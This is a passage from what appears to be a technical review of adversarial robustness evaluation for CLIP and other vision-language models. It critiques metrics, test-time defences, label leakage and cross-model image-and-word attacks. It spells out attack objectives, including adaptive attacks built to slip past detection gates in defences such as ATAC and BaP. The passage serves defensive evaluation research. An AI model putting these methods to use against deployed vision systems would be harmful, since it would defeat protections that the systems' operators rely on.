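The simplest remedy is a table that lists the result for every dataset, which most of the papers above include. Readers can then recompute the average without PCAM or the fine-tuning set, as in the examples here. They can't do this when a paper reports averages over several budgets without such a table.

Papers also combine clean and robust accuracy into one number, to catch defences that buy one with the other. Yu and colleagues use the ordinary mean in their ablation. It gives undefended CLIP 34.7 (from 64.4% clean and 4.9% robust) and the plain classification loss 37.2 (from 45.0% and 29.5%), so a model with almost no robustness looks nearly as good as one with a lot. Lu and colleagues use the harmonic mean of clean accuracy $C$ and robust accuracy $R$:

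$$H = \frac{2CR}{C+R}$$

The harmonic mean ($H$) of clean and robust accuracy stays low whenever either number is low. For the same two models, it would be 9.1 and 35.6. In the 2026 test, TeCoA has an $H$ of 35.5, PMG-AFT 39.8 and UCAT 40.4, while FARE has 20.6 despite a clean accuracy nine points above TeCoA's. The harmonic mean doesn't help with PCAM, though, because a model that always gives the same answer has 50% clean and robust accuracy, and so an $H$ of 50.

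Lu and colleagues also test on MS-COCO, a set of everyday photographs that can each have several correct labels. They take each model's three highest-ranked labels and compute F1, which combines the share of those labels that are correct with the share of all correct labels found. An attack at 1/255 lowers F1 from 45.9 to 25.5 for undefended CLIP, from 34.1 to 30.6 for TeCoA and from 42.1 to 37.0 for UCAT. The harmonic mean of clean and attacked F1 is 32.8 for undefended CLIP and 32.3 for TeCoA, so TeCoA does slightly worse than no defence by this measure. At 2/255 the order reverses, with 16.7 for undefended CLIP and 29.0 for TeCoA.

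## Checks on whether the attack was strong enough

Robust accuracy is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, because it covers only the attacks that the testers ran. When testers run a set of attacks $A$, and attack $a$ produces the perturbation $\delta_{i,a}$ for image $i$, the combined score is

$$R_A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \min_{a \in A} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i + \delta_{i,a}) = y_i]$$

An image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack in the set, so adding an attack can lower robust accuracy, $R_A$, but never raise it. Suppose one attack causes errors on 60 of 100 images, another causes errors on 50, and 40 images are in both groups. Together the attacks cause errors on 70 images, so $R_A$ is 30%, compared with 40% and 50% for the two attacks separately.

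Several published defences of CLIP have scores that are too high to be worst-case accuracies. Worst-case accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, and it cannot rise with the perturbation budget, because a larger budget still allows every smaller perturbation. At a budget of 127.5/255, half the pixel range, it must drop to chance, because the attacker can turn every image into the same grey square. If a score breaks any of these rules, the attack missed perturbations that would have lowered the score.

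### AutoAttack and adaptive attacks

The result of PGD depends on the loss function, the step size and the number of steps, and testers can choose these badly. AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020, leaves them few such choices. The version Su and Balogh used contains six attacks. Five use gradients, some to push the image away from its correct class and others to push it towards a particular wrong one. The sixth tries random changes and keeps those that help the attack, so it can work even where gradients are useless.

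Test-time defences also need to be tested with an adaptive attack, because the steps they add to CLIP can block gradients without removing the weakness. A gate that switches a correction on or off has a slope of zero almost everywhere, and a defence that adds random noise has a different gradient on each run. In an adaptive attack, the attacker replaces the gate with a smooth function, averages the gradient over many random draws, and raises the loss of the whole defended system.

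### Attackers who know the model but not the defence

Most tests of CLIP's test-time defences do not go that far. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, introduced test-time counterattacks (TTC), which they describe as the first test-time defence for CLIP. They had noticed that adding a small amount of random noise to an attacked image moves its embedding unusually little. TTC therefore adds noise to each input and treats the image as attacked if the embedding moves by less than 20% of its length. It then uses PGD defensively, changing the image by up to 4/255 to move its embedding as far as possible from its attacked position.

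TTC raised CLIP's average robust accuracy on 16 datasets from 2.7% to 39.2% under attacks at 1/255, but lowered clean accuracy by 1.8 points. At 4/255, robust accuracy with TTC was 20.6%, but Xing and colleagues increased the number of counterattack steps from two to five for this test. A defender would not know the attacker's budget in advance, and they recommend no more than three steps in that case.

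Two other defences appear in many comparisons. R-TPT makes 64 altered copies of the image, adjusts the prompt so that predictions on them become more certain, and combines the predictions with less weight on outliers. AOM adds random noise to several copies of the image and averages their embeddings to get an anchor, $f_{\text{anc}}$. It then moves the image's own embedding $f$ towards the anchor and beyond:

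$$\tilde f = f + \alpha\,(f_{\text{anc}} - f)$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the corrected embedding equals the anchor. At a commonly used setting of 1.2, it overshoots the anchor by a fifth of the distance from the uncorrected embedding to the anchor.

According to *ReACT-CLIP* (Malik, Aremu and colleagues, 2026), the tests of TTC, R-TPT, AOM and several later defences all assume the same attacker. This attacker has CLIP's weights, the class names and the prompts, but does not know that a defence will be applied and computes the perturbation against undefended CLIP. The attack is in effect a transfer attack from undefended CLIP to the defended system.

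Comparisons between TTC and fine-tuned models are uneven. Xing and colleagues report robust accuracy of 20.6% for TTC at 4/255 and 10.0% for a TeCoA model trained at that budget. The attacker had access to TeCoA's whole defence, which is in its weights, but to only part of the TTC system.

Running AutoAttack against undefended CLIP does not fix this. AutoAttack normally runs its attacks in sequence, and each one receives only the images on which the earlier ones failed. The first attack succeeds on nearly every image against undefended CLIP, so almost none are left for the others. Malik and colleagues state that they ran all their attacks, including AutoAttack, against undefended CLIP, so their AutoAttack scores probably reflect little more than the first attack.

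Test-time defences were already known to be weak on ordinary image classifiers. Xing and colleagues adapted three of them to CLIP. Anti-adversary changes the image to make the model more confident in its current answer, Hedge Defense changes it to raise the loss on all classes at once, and test-time transformation ensembling averages predictions over crops and flips. At 4/255, the three defences reached robust accuracies of 0.5%, 1.2% and 7.8% respectively, even though the attacker did not know about them. Xing and colleagues list as a limitation of their own method that adaptive attacks can get round test-time defences on conventional models.

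### Robust accuracy above clean accuracy

The ATAC paper reports the most extreme scores of this kind and investigates their source. ATAC makes five altered copies of each image, one flipped and four rotated by 15 or 30 degrees in either direction. If the average cosine similarity between the resulting embedding shifts and their mean exceeds 0.85, ATAC treats the image as attacked and moves its embedding by seven times the mean shift, in a direction meant to lead back to the true class.

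Su and Balogh compared it with other defences on 13 datasets, using ten steps of PGD against plain CLIP at 4/255.

| Defence | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6 | 0.1 |
| Transformation ensembling | 63.0 | 8.6 |
| TTC | 58.7 | 19.7 |
| R-TPT | 60.4 | 33.1 |
| ATAC | 60.2 | 80.9 |

ATAC's robust accuracy is higher than its clean accuracy on all 13 datasets. On Country211, where the task is to name the country in which a photo was taken, its clean accuracy is 16.5% and its robust accuracy is 65.6%. Taken at face value, these figures would mean that the attack roughly quadruples CLIP's accuracy.

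The scores also rise with the budget. ATAC averages 60.0% on the same datasets at 1/255, 21 points lower than at 4/255. Every perturbation allowed at 1/255 is also allowed at 4/255, so worst-case accuracy at 4/255 can be no higher than 60.0%. Su and Balogh also tried a budget of 127.5/255 on six datasets, and ATAC averaged 88.7%. It scored 98% on CIFAR-10, although an attacker with that budget could turn every image the same grey and reduce accuracy to 10%.

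The attack may leave a trace of the correct answer. Untargeted PGD follows the gradient of the loss for the true label, which moves the embedding away from the true class. A defence that estimates the direction of this move and reverses it is using information that came from the true label through the attack.

A simple model shows how such a reversal can overshoot. Let $c$ be the image's original cosine with the correct prompt, and suppose the attack lowers it by $s$. Noise or rotation disrupts the perturbation, so the altered copies recover a fraction $r$ of that loss. If the defence moves the embedding $\alpha$ times the distance from the attacked image to the average copy, and the effect of rescaling is small, the corrected cosine is

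$$\tilde c = c - s + \alpha r s = c + (\alpha r - 1)\,s$$

When $\alpha r$ is greater than 1, the attack raises the cosine, and a stronger attack raises it further.

Suppose CLIP mistakes a photograph of a cat for a fox, with cosines of 0.22 for cat and 0.24 for fox. The attack lowers the cat cosine by 0.10, to 0.12, and, for simplicity, leaves the fox cosine unchanged. If the copies recover 60% of the loss and $\alpha$ is 2.4, the corrected cat cosine is $0.12 + 2.4 \times 0.6 \times 0.10 = 0.264$. The answer changes to "cat", which CLIP had not given for the original photograph. With $\alpha$ at 1.2, the corrected cat cosine would be 0.192 and the answer would stay "fox".

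To test the explanation, Su and Balogh varied how much the attack depended on the true label. They used six datasets, on which ATAC's clean accuracy averages 58.1%.

| Attack against plain CLIP | ATAC robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| PGD at 127.5/255 | 88.7 |
| PGD at 4/255 | 81.4 |
| PGD, stopped as soon as CLIP is wrong | 54.1 |
| PGD without labels, moving the embedding as far as possible | 37.5 |
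| PGD towards a chosen wrong class | 35.4 |

ATAC did worse the less the attack used the true label. The label-free attack is the weakest in the table against undefended CLIP, leaving 10.0% of images correctly classified when the others leave almost none, but it damages ATAC far more than ordinary PGD does. An attack's strength against plain CLIP is therefore a poor predictor of its strength against a defended system.

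Su and Balogh write that cases where robust accuracy exceeds clean accuracy disappear completely once the attack relies less on the label. Their figures show an exception on DTD, the texture dataset, where ATAC scores 49.7% against the early-stopped attack and 38.5% on clean images. The claim holds for the other datasets and for the two attacks at the bottom of the table.

The same experiment casts doubt on ATAC's AutoAttack result. On the same six datasets at 4/255, ATAC averages 60.2% under AutoAttack but 35.4% under plain PGD towards a wrong class, even though the version of AutoAttack used also includes attacks towards wrong classes. If AutoAttack had applied all its attacks to the defended system and kept the most damaging result for each image, the score should have been about as low or lower. AutoAttack probably stopped instead at the first attack that fooled plain CLIP.

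### ATAC under attacks designed for it

Su and Balogh went on to design two adaptive attacks with full knowledge of ATAC, including its rotations, threshold and step size. ATAC's gate is either open or closed, depending on whether the average cosine $q$ passes 0.85. The attacks replace it with a smooth version:

$$g = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-40\,(q - 0.85)}}$$

The gate is 98% open at $q = 0.95$ and 2% open at $q = 0.75$, so it behaves much like the original but has a slope that the attacker can follow. One attack, Avoid, tries to fool CLIP while keeping $q$ low, so that ATAC applies no correction. The other, Lure, raises $q$ so that ATAC applies the correction, and searches for a perturbation whose corrected embedding is wrong.

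Lure is much stronger than Avoid. Across six datasets at 4/255, the paper reports average robust accuracy for ATAC of 76.7% under ordinary PGD and 7.2% under Lure. TTC falls from 16.5% to 1.3% under an adaptive attack designed for it. These averages differ slightly from those calculated from the paper's results for individual datasets, which are 79.7% and 7.7% for ATAC and 16.5% and 1.1% for TTC. Under Avoid, ATAC's average is about 24% by either calculation. Su and Balogh attribute Avoid's weakness to a conflict between its two aims, since raising the loss for the true label tends to produce the consistent shifts that open the gate.

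The adaptive results allow a fairer comparison with adversarial fine-tuning. A fine-tuned model has no extra steps, so ordinary PGD against it already targets the whole defence. The table below averages Su and Balogh's figures over the same six datasets, all at 4/255.

| Defence | Clean accuracy (%) | Attacker unaware of the defence (%) | Attacker who knows it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 32.5 | – | 6.8 |
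| PMG-AFT | 34.1 | – | 7.6 |
| TTC | 54.7 | 16.5 | 1.1 |
| ATAC | 57.3 | 79.7 | 7.7 |

ATAC's lead of more than 70 points in robust accuracy over the fine-tuned models disappears when the attacker knows as much about ATAC as about them. Its clean accuracy is still over 20 points higher than theirs, at about the same robust accuracy. TTC does worse than either fine-tuned model. Its settings may partly explain this, as Su and Balogh list a counterattack budget of 2/255 for TTC in the adaptive tests and 4/255 in the main ones.

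Small samples also make the last column imprecise. All the adaptive scores are multiples of 1/240, so each dataset probably had 240 test images, and its result could be off by about three points. The attacks took only ten steps, so 7.7% is again an upper bound. On EuroSAT, ATAC's 6.3% is already below the roughly 10% that always giving the same answer would score.

### Which images to attack

Testers also have to decide whether to attack images that the model already gets wrong. If they do, a correcting defence can turn some of the wrong answers into right ones, as in the cat example. Malik and colleagues call this label leakage and measured how much it adds to the scores of AOM and Defend-CLIP. Defend-CLIP applies the same correction as AOM, but only when an image's response to noise looks suspicious.

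The evaluation covered attacked versions of all the images in 12 datasets, more than 140,000 in total. Undefended CLIP averages 66.5% on the clean images, so a defence that only undoes attacks should not score higher. With $\alpha$ at 2.4 and the best amount of noise for each attack budget, robust accuracy was 73.5% at 1/255, 81.9% at 4/255, 80.6% at 8/255 and 85.3% at 16/255. At the peak, the procedure corrected about two-thirds of CLIP's original mistakes.

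A control experiment ties this effect to the attack. Malik and colleagues applied the correction to the images that CLIP had misclassified, without attacking them first, and almost none became correct. When the images were attacked first, the same correction fixed tens of thousands of them. The correction does not repair mistakes in general, so the information about the right answer must have come from the perturbation.

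Those scores come from an unusually strong correction. At Defend-CLIP's published setting ($\alpha = 1.2$), leakage adds 3.7 points at 1/255, 4.5 at 4/255, 2.3 at 8/255 and 0.5 at 16/255. These gains are still large enough to change the order of two competing methods. Leakage can also lead to bad tuning, because in these tests a developer who looked only at the inflated score would always have picked the largest $\alpha$ available.

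Malik and colleagues do not rescore ATAC, but ATAC's published figures imply a minimum for its leakage. CLIP correctly classifies 15.3% of Country211 without an attack, and ATAC scores 65.6% under attack. At least 50 of those percentage points therefore come from photographs that CLIP misclassified before the attack.

The remedy is to attack only the images that undefended CLIP classifies correctly. The others go through the defence unaltered and still count in the accuracy total. Suppose CLIP classifies 66 of 100 images correctly, and the defence restores 60 of those after an attack. If the testers also attack the other 34, leakage might turn 22 of them into correct answers, whereas without an attack the defence has no trace of one to use and probably fixes none.

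| Counting rule | Correct among the 66 | Correct among the 34 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack all 100 images | 60 | 22 | 82% |
| Attack only the 66 | 60 | 0 | 60% |
| Attack only the 66, and also require a correct answer without the attack | 54 | 0 | 54% |

The last row applies a stricter rule than Malik and colleagues use. A defence can make CLIP misclassify images that it would otherwise have classified correctly. The example assumes that six of the 60 restored images are misclassified when they pass through the defence without an attack. An attacker could leave those six unaltered, so they should not count as robust.

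Malik and colleagues used their remedy to retest earlier defences and their own, ReACT-CLIP, on the 12 datasets. ReACT-CLIP resembles AOM but sets the amount of noise for each image based on how the embedding responds to weak and strong noise. It skips the correction when the image seems clean. All scores are for ten steps of PGD.

| Defence | Clean (%) | 1/255 (%) | 4/255 (%) | 8/255 (%) | 16/255 (%) |
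|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5 | 3.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TTC | 62.6 | 32.4 | 23.3 | 9.7 | 5.5 |
| AOM | 50.6 | 55.9 | 49.6 | 30.8 | 13.3 |
| Defend-CLIP | 62.7 | 47.4 | 46.9 | 28.1 | 10.6 |
| ReACT-CLIP | 65.4 | 58.5 | 61.0 | 59.9 | 59.8 |

No defence now exceeds 66.5% accuracy, but AOM is still 5.3 points more accurate under attack at 1/255 than on clean images. Its correction evidently causes errors on many images that CLIP had classified correctly, and the trace left by the attack helps AOM get some of them right. Attacking only the images that CLIP classified correctly stops defences from getting undeserved credit for fixing CLIP's original mistakes, but the attack still reveals the labels of the images it alters.

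TTC shows no obvious benefit from leakage. Its average score over the same 12 datasets at 4/255 is 21.2% in Su and Balogh's tests, which attacked every image, and 23.3% under the remedy. This fits the explanation, because TTC pushes the embedding away from its current position and is not designed to retrace the attacker's path.

ReACT-CLIP is more accurate at 4/255 than at 1/255, which breaks the rule about budgets, because an attacker with the larger budget could have used the smaller perturbations. Its worst-case accuracy at 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255 is therefore at most 58.5%. Malik and colleagues explain that weak attacks are harder to tell from clean images, so the defence leaves some of them uncorrected. An attacker could therefore start by making the image look clean enough to avoid the correction.

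### How realistic is an unaware attacker?

Malik and colleagues chose an attacker who knows nothing of ReACT-CLIP. They argue that this is realistic because anyone can compute attacks on CLIP's public weights, while a company that uses CLIP need not reveal what it does to images before classifying them. The defender in their tests doesn't know the attacker's budget either. They also note that earlier papers used the same attacker, which makes scores comparable.

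Someone who attacks many services at once may well prepare images against plain CLIP, and a defence that stops those images is useful. But a score on those images measures protection from attacks aimed at a different system, not from an attacker who adapts to the defence. Adapting to ReACT-CLIP wouldn't require much guesswork, because its code is public and it uses the same settings for every dataset and every budget.

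The second argument is that ATAC is slower to attack. Su and Balogh found that an adaptive attack took 0.65 seconds per image against ATAC and 0.15 seconds or less against TTC, and they count this as an advantage of ATAC. At that speed, attacking 1,000 images takes about 11 minutes. The extra time might discourage an attacker who needs millions of images, but not one who needs a few.

An attacker may not even need to know the defence to defeat it. In *Backdoor as Probe*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) retested several earlier defences with the AutoAttack component that pushes images towards wrong classes. On six general-object datasets at 4/255, TTC's robust accuracy fell from 14.7% under PGD to 0.6%, and Anti-adversary's fell from 22.6% to 2.7%. R-TPT's fell less, from 36.2% to 28.4%, and by only 3.6 points on fine-grained datasets. Both attacks are general-purpose, so these results do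 not show how R-TPT would fare against an attack designed for it.

Measured robustness depends heavily on the choice of attack, even on a single dataset. Wang and colleagues tested TTC on ImageNet with seven attacks at 4/255, and its robust accuracy ranged from 0.3% to 25.4%. A paper that ran only the weakest attack would have reported a modest success, but 0.3% is the figure to use because an attacker can choose the strongest.

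Wang and colleagues' own defence, BaP, changes one layer of CLIP's image encoder so that attacked images produce a large response in a chosen direction. If the response $p(x)$ passes a threshold $\tau_p$, BaP alters the image to move its embedding back towards those of clean images. On ImageNet at 1/255, it has 60.3% clean accuracy and 39.6% robust accuracy under PGD. Their adaptive attack tries to make the edited model wrong and also to keep the response below the threshold:

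$$\max_{\delta}\; L(x+\delta, y) - \beta \max\big(0,\; p(x+\delta) - \tau_p\big)$$

Robust accuracy falls to 27.2% with $\beta$ at 0.1 but rises again to 34.7% with $\beta$ at 1, because the attack then optimises more for staying hidden and less for changing the answer. An attacker could try several values of $\beta$ on each image and keep whichever worked, so the combined robust accuracy would be 27.2% or lower.

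This attack also covers less of the defence than Lure, the attack on ATAC, did. Its objective includes the edited network and the detector but not the step that alters suspicious images. Lure reduced ATAC's score to under 8% by choosing perturbations that still worked after ATAC corrected the image. An equivalent attack on BaP would compute the loss after the image is altered, and could reduce the score well below 27.2%.

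## Retrieval, grounding and entailment datasets under attack

In the classification tests, the tester writes the text, so the attacker can change only the image. Retrieval, visual grounding and visual entailment take a sentence as part of the input, so an attacker may change the words as well as the image. Most published results come from four datasets.

| Dataset | Task | Images | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
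| Flickr30K | Retrieval | 31,783 | Five captions per image |
| MSCOCO | Retrieval | 123,287 | About five captions per image |
| RefCOCO+ | Grounding | 19,992, from MSCOCO | 141,564 phrases for 49,856 objects |
| SNLI-VE | Entailment | Taken from Flickr30K | Sentences labelled entailment, neutral or contradiction |

### Where the images and sentences come from

Flickr30K and MSCOCO consist of everyday photographs that paid workers captioned, with about five captions per image. Attack papers use a fixed test split of each, with 1,000 images for Flickr30K and 5,000 for MSCOCO. A search ranks all the images or all the captions in the split. MSCOCO therefore has five times as many candidates, and the same attack can displace the correct result more easily.

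RefCOCO+ came from a two-player game. One player saw a photograph with an object marked and wrote a phrase for it, and the other had to click on the right object. The rules banned location phrases such as "man on the left", so players described appearance instead, as in "man in the yellow shirt". The test images are split into test A, which contains people, and test B, which contains other objects.

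SNLI-VE adapts SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. For SNLI, workers read a Flickr30K caption and wrote one sentence that must be true of the scene, one that might be true and one that must be false. SNLI-VE replaces the caption with the photograph and keeps the labels. Some labels don't fit the photograph because the workers saw only the caption.

### What counts as a successful attack

In retrieval, the model outputs a ranked list. An attack succeeds at Recall@1 if a labelled match ranked first before the attack and none does afterwards. In image-to-text retrieval, the attack therefore has to keep all five of the image's captions out of first place.

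In entailment, ALBEF and TCL output a probability for each of the three labels. Zhang and colleagues, who introduced the Co-Attack method in 2022, kept only the test pairs labelled "entailment", so an attack succeeded when the model stopped giving that label. Their results do not measure how easily an attacker could make a false sentence look true, which may be the more harmful error.

In grounding, ALBEF computes a map of the image areas that match the phrase and uses it to rank boxes that an object detector proposes. The answer usually counts as correct if the top-ranked box overlaps the true one by at least half. An attack succeeds if it makes the model choose a wrong box.

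Of the models tested, only ALBEF can do grounding, so all the grounding results below come from it.

### Attacking the image and the text together

The standard protocol lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to 2/255 and replace one word per sentence. Most papers use BERT-Attack to replace the word. It finds the words that influence the model most, then uses BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, to generate substitutes. It keeps the substitute that moves the embedding furthest.

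If an attacker computes the image and text changes separately, they may work against each other. Zhang and colleagues show an entailment example in which the altered image alone fools ALBEF, but adding a separately chosen word makes the attack fail. This can happen because the two changes may shift the joint embedding in opposing directions. If each shift has length 1 and the angle between them is $\theta$, the total shift has length $\sqrt{2 + 2\cos\theta}$, which falls from 1.73 at 60 degrees to 1 at 120 degrees, no more than either change achieves alone. For separately computed changes on SNLI-VE, the angles were spread from 0 to 180 degrees.

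Co-Attack therefore chooses the word first and then computes the image perturbation with the altered sentence in view. For CLIP, with $f_I$ and $f_T$ for the image and text encoders, $x$ and $t$ for the original image and caption, and $x'$ and $t'$ for the altered ones, it solves

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; D\big(f_I(x'), f_I(x)\big) + 3\,D\big(f_I(x'), f_T(t')\big)$$

where $D$ measures how much two embeddings differ. The first term moves the image away from where it was, and the second moves it away from the altered caption. For ALBEF and TCL, the attack applies a similar pair of terms to the joint embedding. Most of the angles then fell below 90 degrees.

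Lu and colleagues designed Set-level Guidance Attack (SGA) in 2023 to make such attacks work on models the attacker cannot inspect. They had noticed a weakness in Co-Attack, which uses only one caption per image. Of the Co-Attack images that matched none of their captions on ALBEF, 50.5% matched one of the unused captions on TCL. SGA has three steps.

1. For each of the picture's captions, replace one word so that the caption moves away from the image.
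2. Perturb the image so that copies of it at five sizes, from half to one and a half times the original, all move away from all the altered captions.
3. Choose the replaced word again, this time to move the caption away from the perturbed image.

With $g(x', s)$ for the image resized by factor $s$ and $t_i'$ for the altered captions, the second step is

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; -\sum_i \sum_s \cos\big(f_T(t_i'),\, f_I(g(x', s))\big)$$

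SGA lowered the 50.5% to 28.9%. An ablation suggests that the resizing mattered more than the extra captions. When Lu and colleagues computed the attack on ALBEF and tried it on TCL, using five captions instead of one raised the success rate from 40.0% to 45.9%, while using five image sizes instead of only the original raised it from 34.0% to 45.9%.

### One attack, three success rates

Zhang and colleagues report that Co-Attack succeeds on CLIP ViT-B/16 in 73.8% of image-to-text searches on Flickr30K. Lu and colleagues ran the same attack on the same encoder and report 93.25%, mostly because the two papers use different denominators to calculate the success rate.

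Neither figure comes with a count, but the counts can be worked out. Zhang and colleagues' rates for this direction are all multiples of 0.1%, which is consistent with shares of the 1,000 test images. Lu and colleagues' rates fit a total of 815, since 93.25% is 760 out of 815 and the 79.75% they give for separately computed changes is 650 out of 815. That total is presumably the number of images for which CLIP ranked a correct caption first before the attack. Lu and colleagues' rates for ALBEF fit a total of 959, which agrees with the fine-tuned model's Recall@1 of 95.9%.

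The table works out the rate for Co-Attack and for a weaker attack, which only replaces a word chosen on ALBEF.

| | Co-Attack computed on CLIP | One word chosen on ALBEF |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the attack | 815 | 815 |
| Of these, wrong after the attack | 760 | 238 |
| Share of the 815 | 93.3% | 29.2% |
| Share of all 1,000 images | 76.0% | 23.8% |
| All images wrong after the attack, as a share of 1,000 | 94.5% | 42.3% |

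The last row adds the 185 images that CLIP already got wrong and assumes that the attack corrects none of them, so even an attack that does nothing would have a rate of 18.5%. *SA-Attack* (He, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines the rate as the percentage of attacked images whose correct result is missing from the top K, which matches this row, but its published numbers are consistent with dividing by 815.

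On the same scale, Co-Attack reaches 73.8% in the original paper and 76.0% in the later one. The two papers used different step sizes (1.25/255 and 0.5/255), which could explain the remaining difference.

The denominator matters even more on MSCOCO. For text-to-image search with CLIP, Zhang and colleagues report an attack success rate of 32.3%, while Lu and colleagues report 98.8%. The figures agree if CLIP finds the right picture for only about 33% of captions without any attack. Dividing by all captions then caps the success rate at 33%, which makes a model that performs badly to begin with look robust.

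The attack success rate also depends on the choice of $K$. When Lu and colleagues replaced words chosen on ALBEF and ran the searches on CLIP, the success rate was 29.3% at Recall@1, 11.6% at Recall@5 and 6.3% at Recall@10. The Recall@1 rate corresponds to 239 images and the Recall@10 rate to at most 63, so in at least 176 of the 239 cases a correct caption was still among the top ten. A user who looks through a page of results would often still find it.

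### From the source model to other models

The table below gives Lu and colleagues' attack success rates for image-to-text search on Flickr30K at Recall@1, calculated over the images each model got right before the attack. CLIP-ViT uses the ViT-B/16 encoder, and CLIP-CNN uses ResNet-101, a convolutional network.

| Computed on | Tested on | Image only, PGD (%) | One word only (%) | Co-Attack (%) | SGA (%) |
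|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF | ALBEF | 52.5 | 11.6 | 77.2 | 97.2 |
| ALBEF | TCL | 3.1 | 12.6 | 15.2 | 45.4 |
| ALBEF | CLIP-ViT | 9.0 | 29.3 | 23.6 | 33.4 |
| ALBEF | CLIP-CNN | 10.3 | 32.7 | 25.1 | 34.9 |
| CLIP-ViT | CLIP-ViT | 70.9 | 28.3 | 93.3 | 99.1 |
| CLIP-ViT | CLIP-CNN | 5.4 | 30.4 | 32.5 | 38.8 |
| CLIP-ViT | ALBEF | 2.5 | 9.6 | 10.6 | 13.4 |
| CLIP-ViT | TCL | 4.9 | 11.8 | 11.9 | 16.2 |

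An attacker who has the model's weights can make nearly every search fail. When the attack is computed on one model and used against another, the Set-level Guidance Attack (SGA) succeeds in 13% to 45% of searches. It works best when computed on ALBEF and used against TCL, which has the same architecture. Adversarial images and text computed on CLIP do little harm to ALBEF or TCL.

Pixel changes cause most of the damage to the model used to compute them (the source model), but can have little effect on other models. When PGD computes the changes on ALBEF, its success rate is 52.5% on ALBEF and 3.1% on TCL. Word changes do about as much damage to other models as to the source model, and sometimes more.

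The pixel changes transfer poorly between ALBEF and TCL, with results among the weakest in the table, even though both models take images of the same size, so resizing doesn't explain why the changes fail. Images do have to be resized between ALBEF, which takes 384 by 384 pixels, and CLIP, which takes 224 by 224, and this blurs the perturbation.

The PGD rates on CLIP may also overstate how well pixel attacks transfer. Before the attack, CLIP gets 815 images right and ALBEF gets 959, so more of CLIP's correct rankings probably have narrow margins that any perturbation could reverse. Testing CLIP with random noise of the same size would show how much of the 9.0% is due to the attack itself.

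Attacks succeed more often on MSCOCO than on Flickr30K. Adversarial examples computed on ALBEF with SGA succeed against TCL in 58.6% of image-to-text searches on MSCOCO, compared with 45.4% on Flickr30K. This gap is expected because MSCOCO has more candidates, and it reflects their number at least as much as any difference in the models' robustness.

### How much does the image contribute?

When attacks are transferred to CLIP, changing one word of the text accounts for most of their success. In tests by He and colleagues, attacks were computed on ALBEF and applied to CLIP-ViT with Flickr30K. Replacing one word succeeded in 29.2% of image-to-text and 43.1% of text-to-image searches. Their rerun of SGA, which also perturbs the image, reached 32.9% and 44.0%. These are gains of 3.7 and 0.9 points, and the first amounts to 30 images out of 815. Lu and colleagues' own figures for SGA show nearly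 the same gains, 4.1 and 1.0 points.

These comparisons slightly understate how much the pixel changes contribute, because SGA and BERT-Attack choose different words. Lu and colleagues also ran each part of SGA alone, again with ALBEF as the source model.

| Tested on | SGA, text only (%) | SGA, image only (%) | SGA, both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCL, image-to-text | 12.6 | 21.2 | 45.4 |
| TCL, text-to-image | 26.4 | 28.0 | 55.3 |
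| CLIP-ViT, image-to-text | 27.2 | 10.9 | 33.4 |
| CLIP-ViT, text-to-image | 36.8 | 16.7 | 44.2 |

Adding SGA's image perturbations to its word changes raises the attack success rate by six to seven points on CLIP and by about 30 on TCL. On TCL, the combined attack's success rate is also higher than the sum of the rates for the image and text attacks alone. The image perturbations therefore help a lot when the attack transfers from ALBEF to TCL, which has the same design, but little when it transfers from ALBEF to CLIP.

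Co-Attack succeeds less often on CLIP than BERT-Attack (23.6% against 29.3%), even though it perturbs both the image and the text while BERT-Attack changes only one word. This is probably because Co-Attack picks its word to disturb ALBEF's joint embedding, which CLIP doesn't have. BERT-Attack in this comparison targets the text encoder's output, which both models have.

On MSCOCO, the two papers differ on how much attacking the image adds. For image-to-text search, with attacks transferred from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT, Lu and colleagues report 44.9% for BERT-Attack, which changes only the text, and 57.1% for SGA, a gap of 12 points. He and colleagues report 53.2% and 57.9%, a gap of under five. The SGA figures nearly match, so the difference comes from the BERT-Attack runs, although He and colleagues say they used the published code with its default settings. Until someone explains the eight-point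 difference between those runs, the MSCOCO results give no reliable estimate of what the image adds.

### Does the altered sentence still describe the picture?

Replacing one word can change what a sentence says, whereas an image perturbation of 2/255 cannot change what a photograph shows. When BERT is used to suggest replacements, the new word fits the rest of the sentence but may not be true of the image. For example, "violin" fits as well as "guitar" in "a man plays a guitar on stage". If a model ranks a photograph of a violinist first after that substitution, it has matched the new sentence correctly, but the benchmark counts the attack as successful.

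Zheng and colleagues (2024) concentrate on images in *A Unified Understanding of Adversarial Vulnerability*, partly because, they say, text attacks risk "semantic distortion" and may introduce spelling errors.

The transfer results are consistent with the new words changing the caption's meaning. Words chosen on ALBEF succeed against CLIP-ViT in 29.3% of searches, and words chosen on CLIP-ViT itself succeed in 28.3%. Knowing the target's text encoder should help if the attack exploited that encoder's quirks, but not if the new word made the caption wrong, because every competent model would react to that.

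This evidence isn't conclusive, since different text encoders may share weaknesses. On ALBEF, replacing one word in each caption succeeds in only 11.6% of image-to-text searches. For most images, ALBEF still retrieves one of the altered captions, so many of those captions must still fit well enough. To separate real failures from correct readings, testers would need people to judge whether each altered caption is still true. They could also replace words at random to measure how much damage losing any word does.

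The problem is worse in the other two tasks. For entailment, Zhang and colleagues tested only sentences that were true of the picture. If the attack turns "a dog is running" into "a cat is running", the correct label changes from entailment to contradiction, but a model that predicts contradiction is counted as fooled. RefCOCO+ bans location words, so its phrases depend on appearance. Replacing "yellow" in "man in the yellow shirt" may make the phrase describe a different man in the photograph.

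Changing words also requires access that the success rates don't account for. In image-to-text search, the captions are the collection being searched, so an attacker must be able to edit the database to alter them. An attacker who can only upload an altered image is limited to the image-only success rate, which for SGA from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT is 10.9% instead of 33.4%. Zheng and colleagues similarly point out that users usually type their own text, whereas systems often collect images automatically.

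### Entailment and grounding

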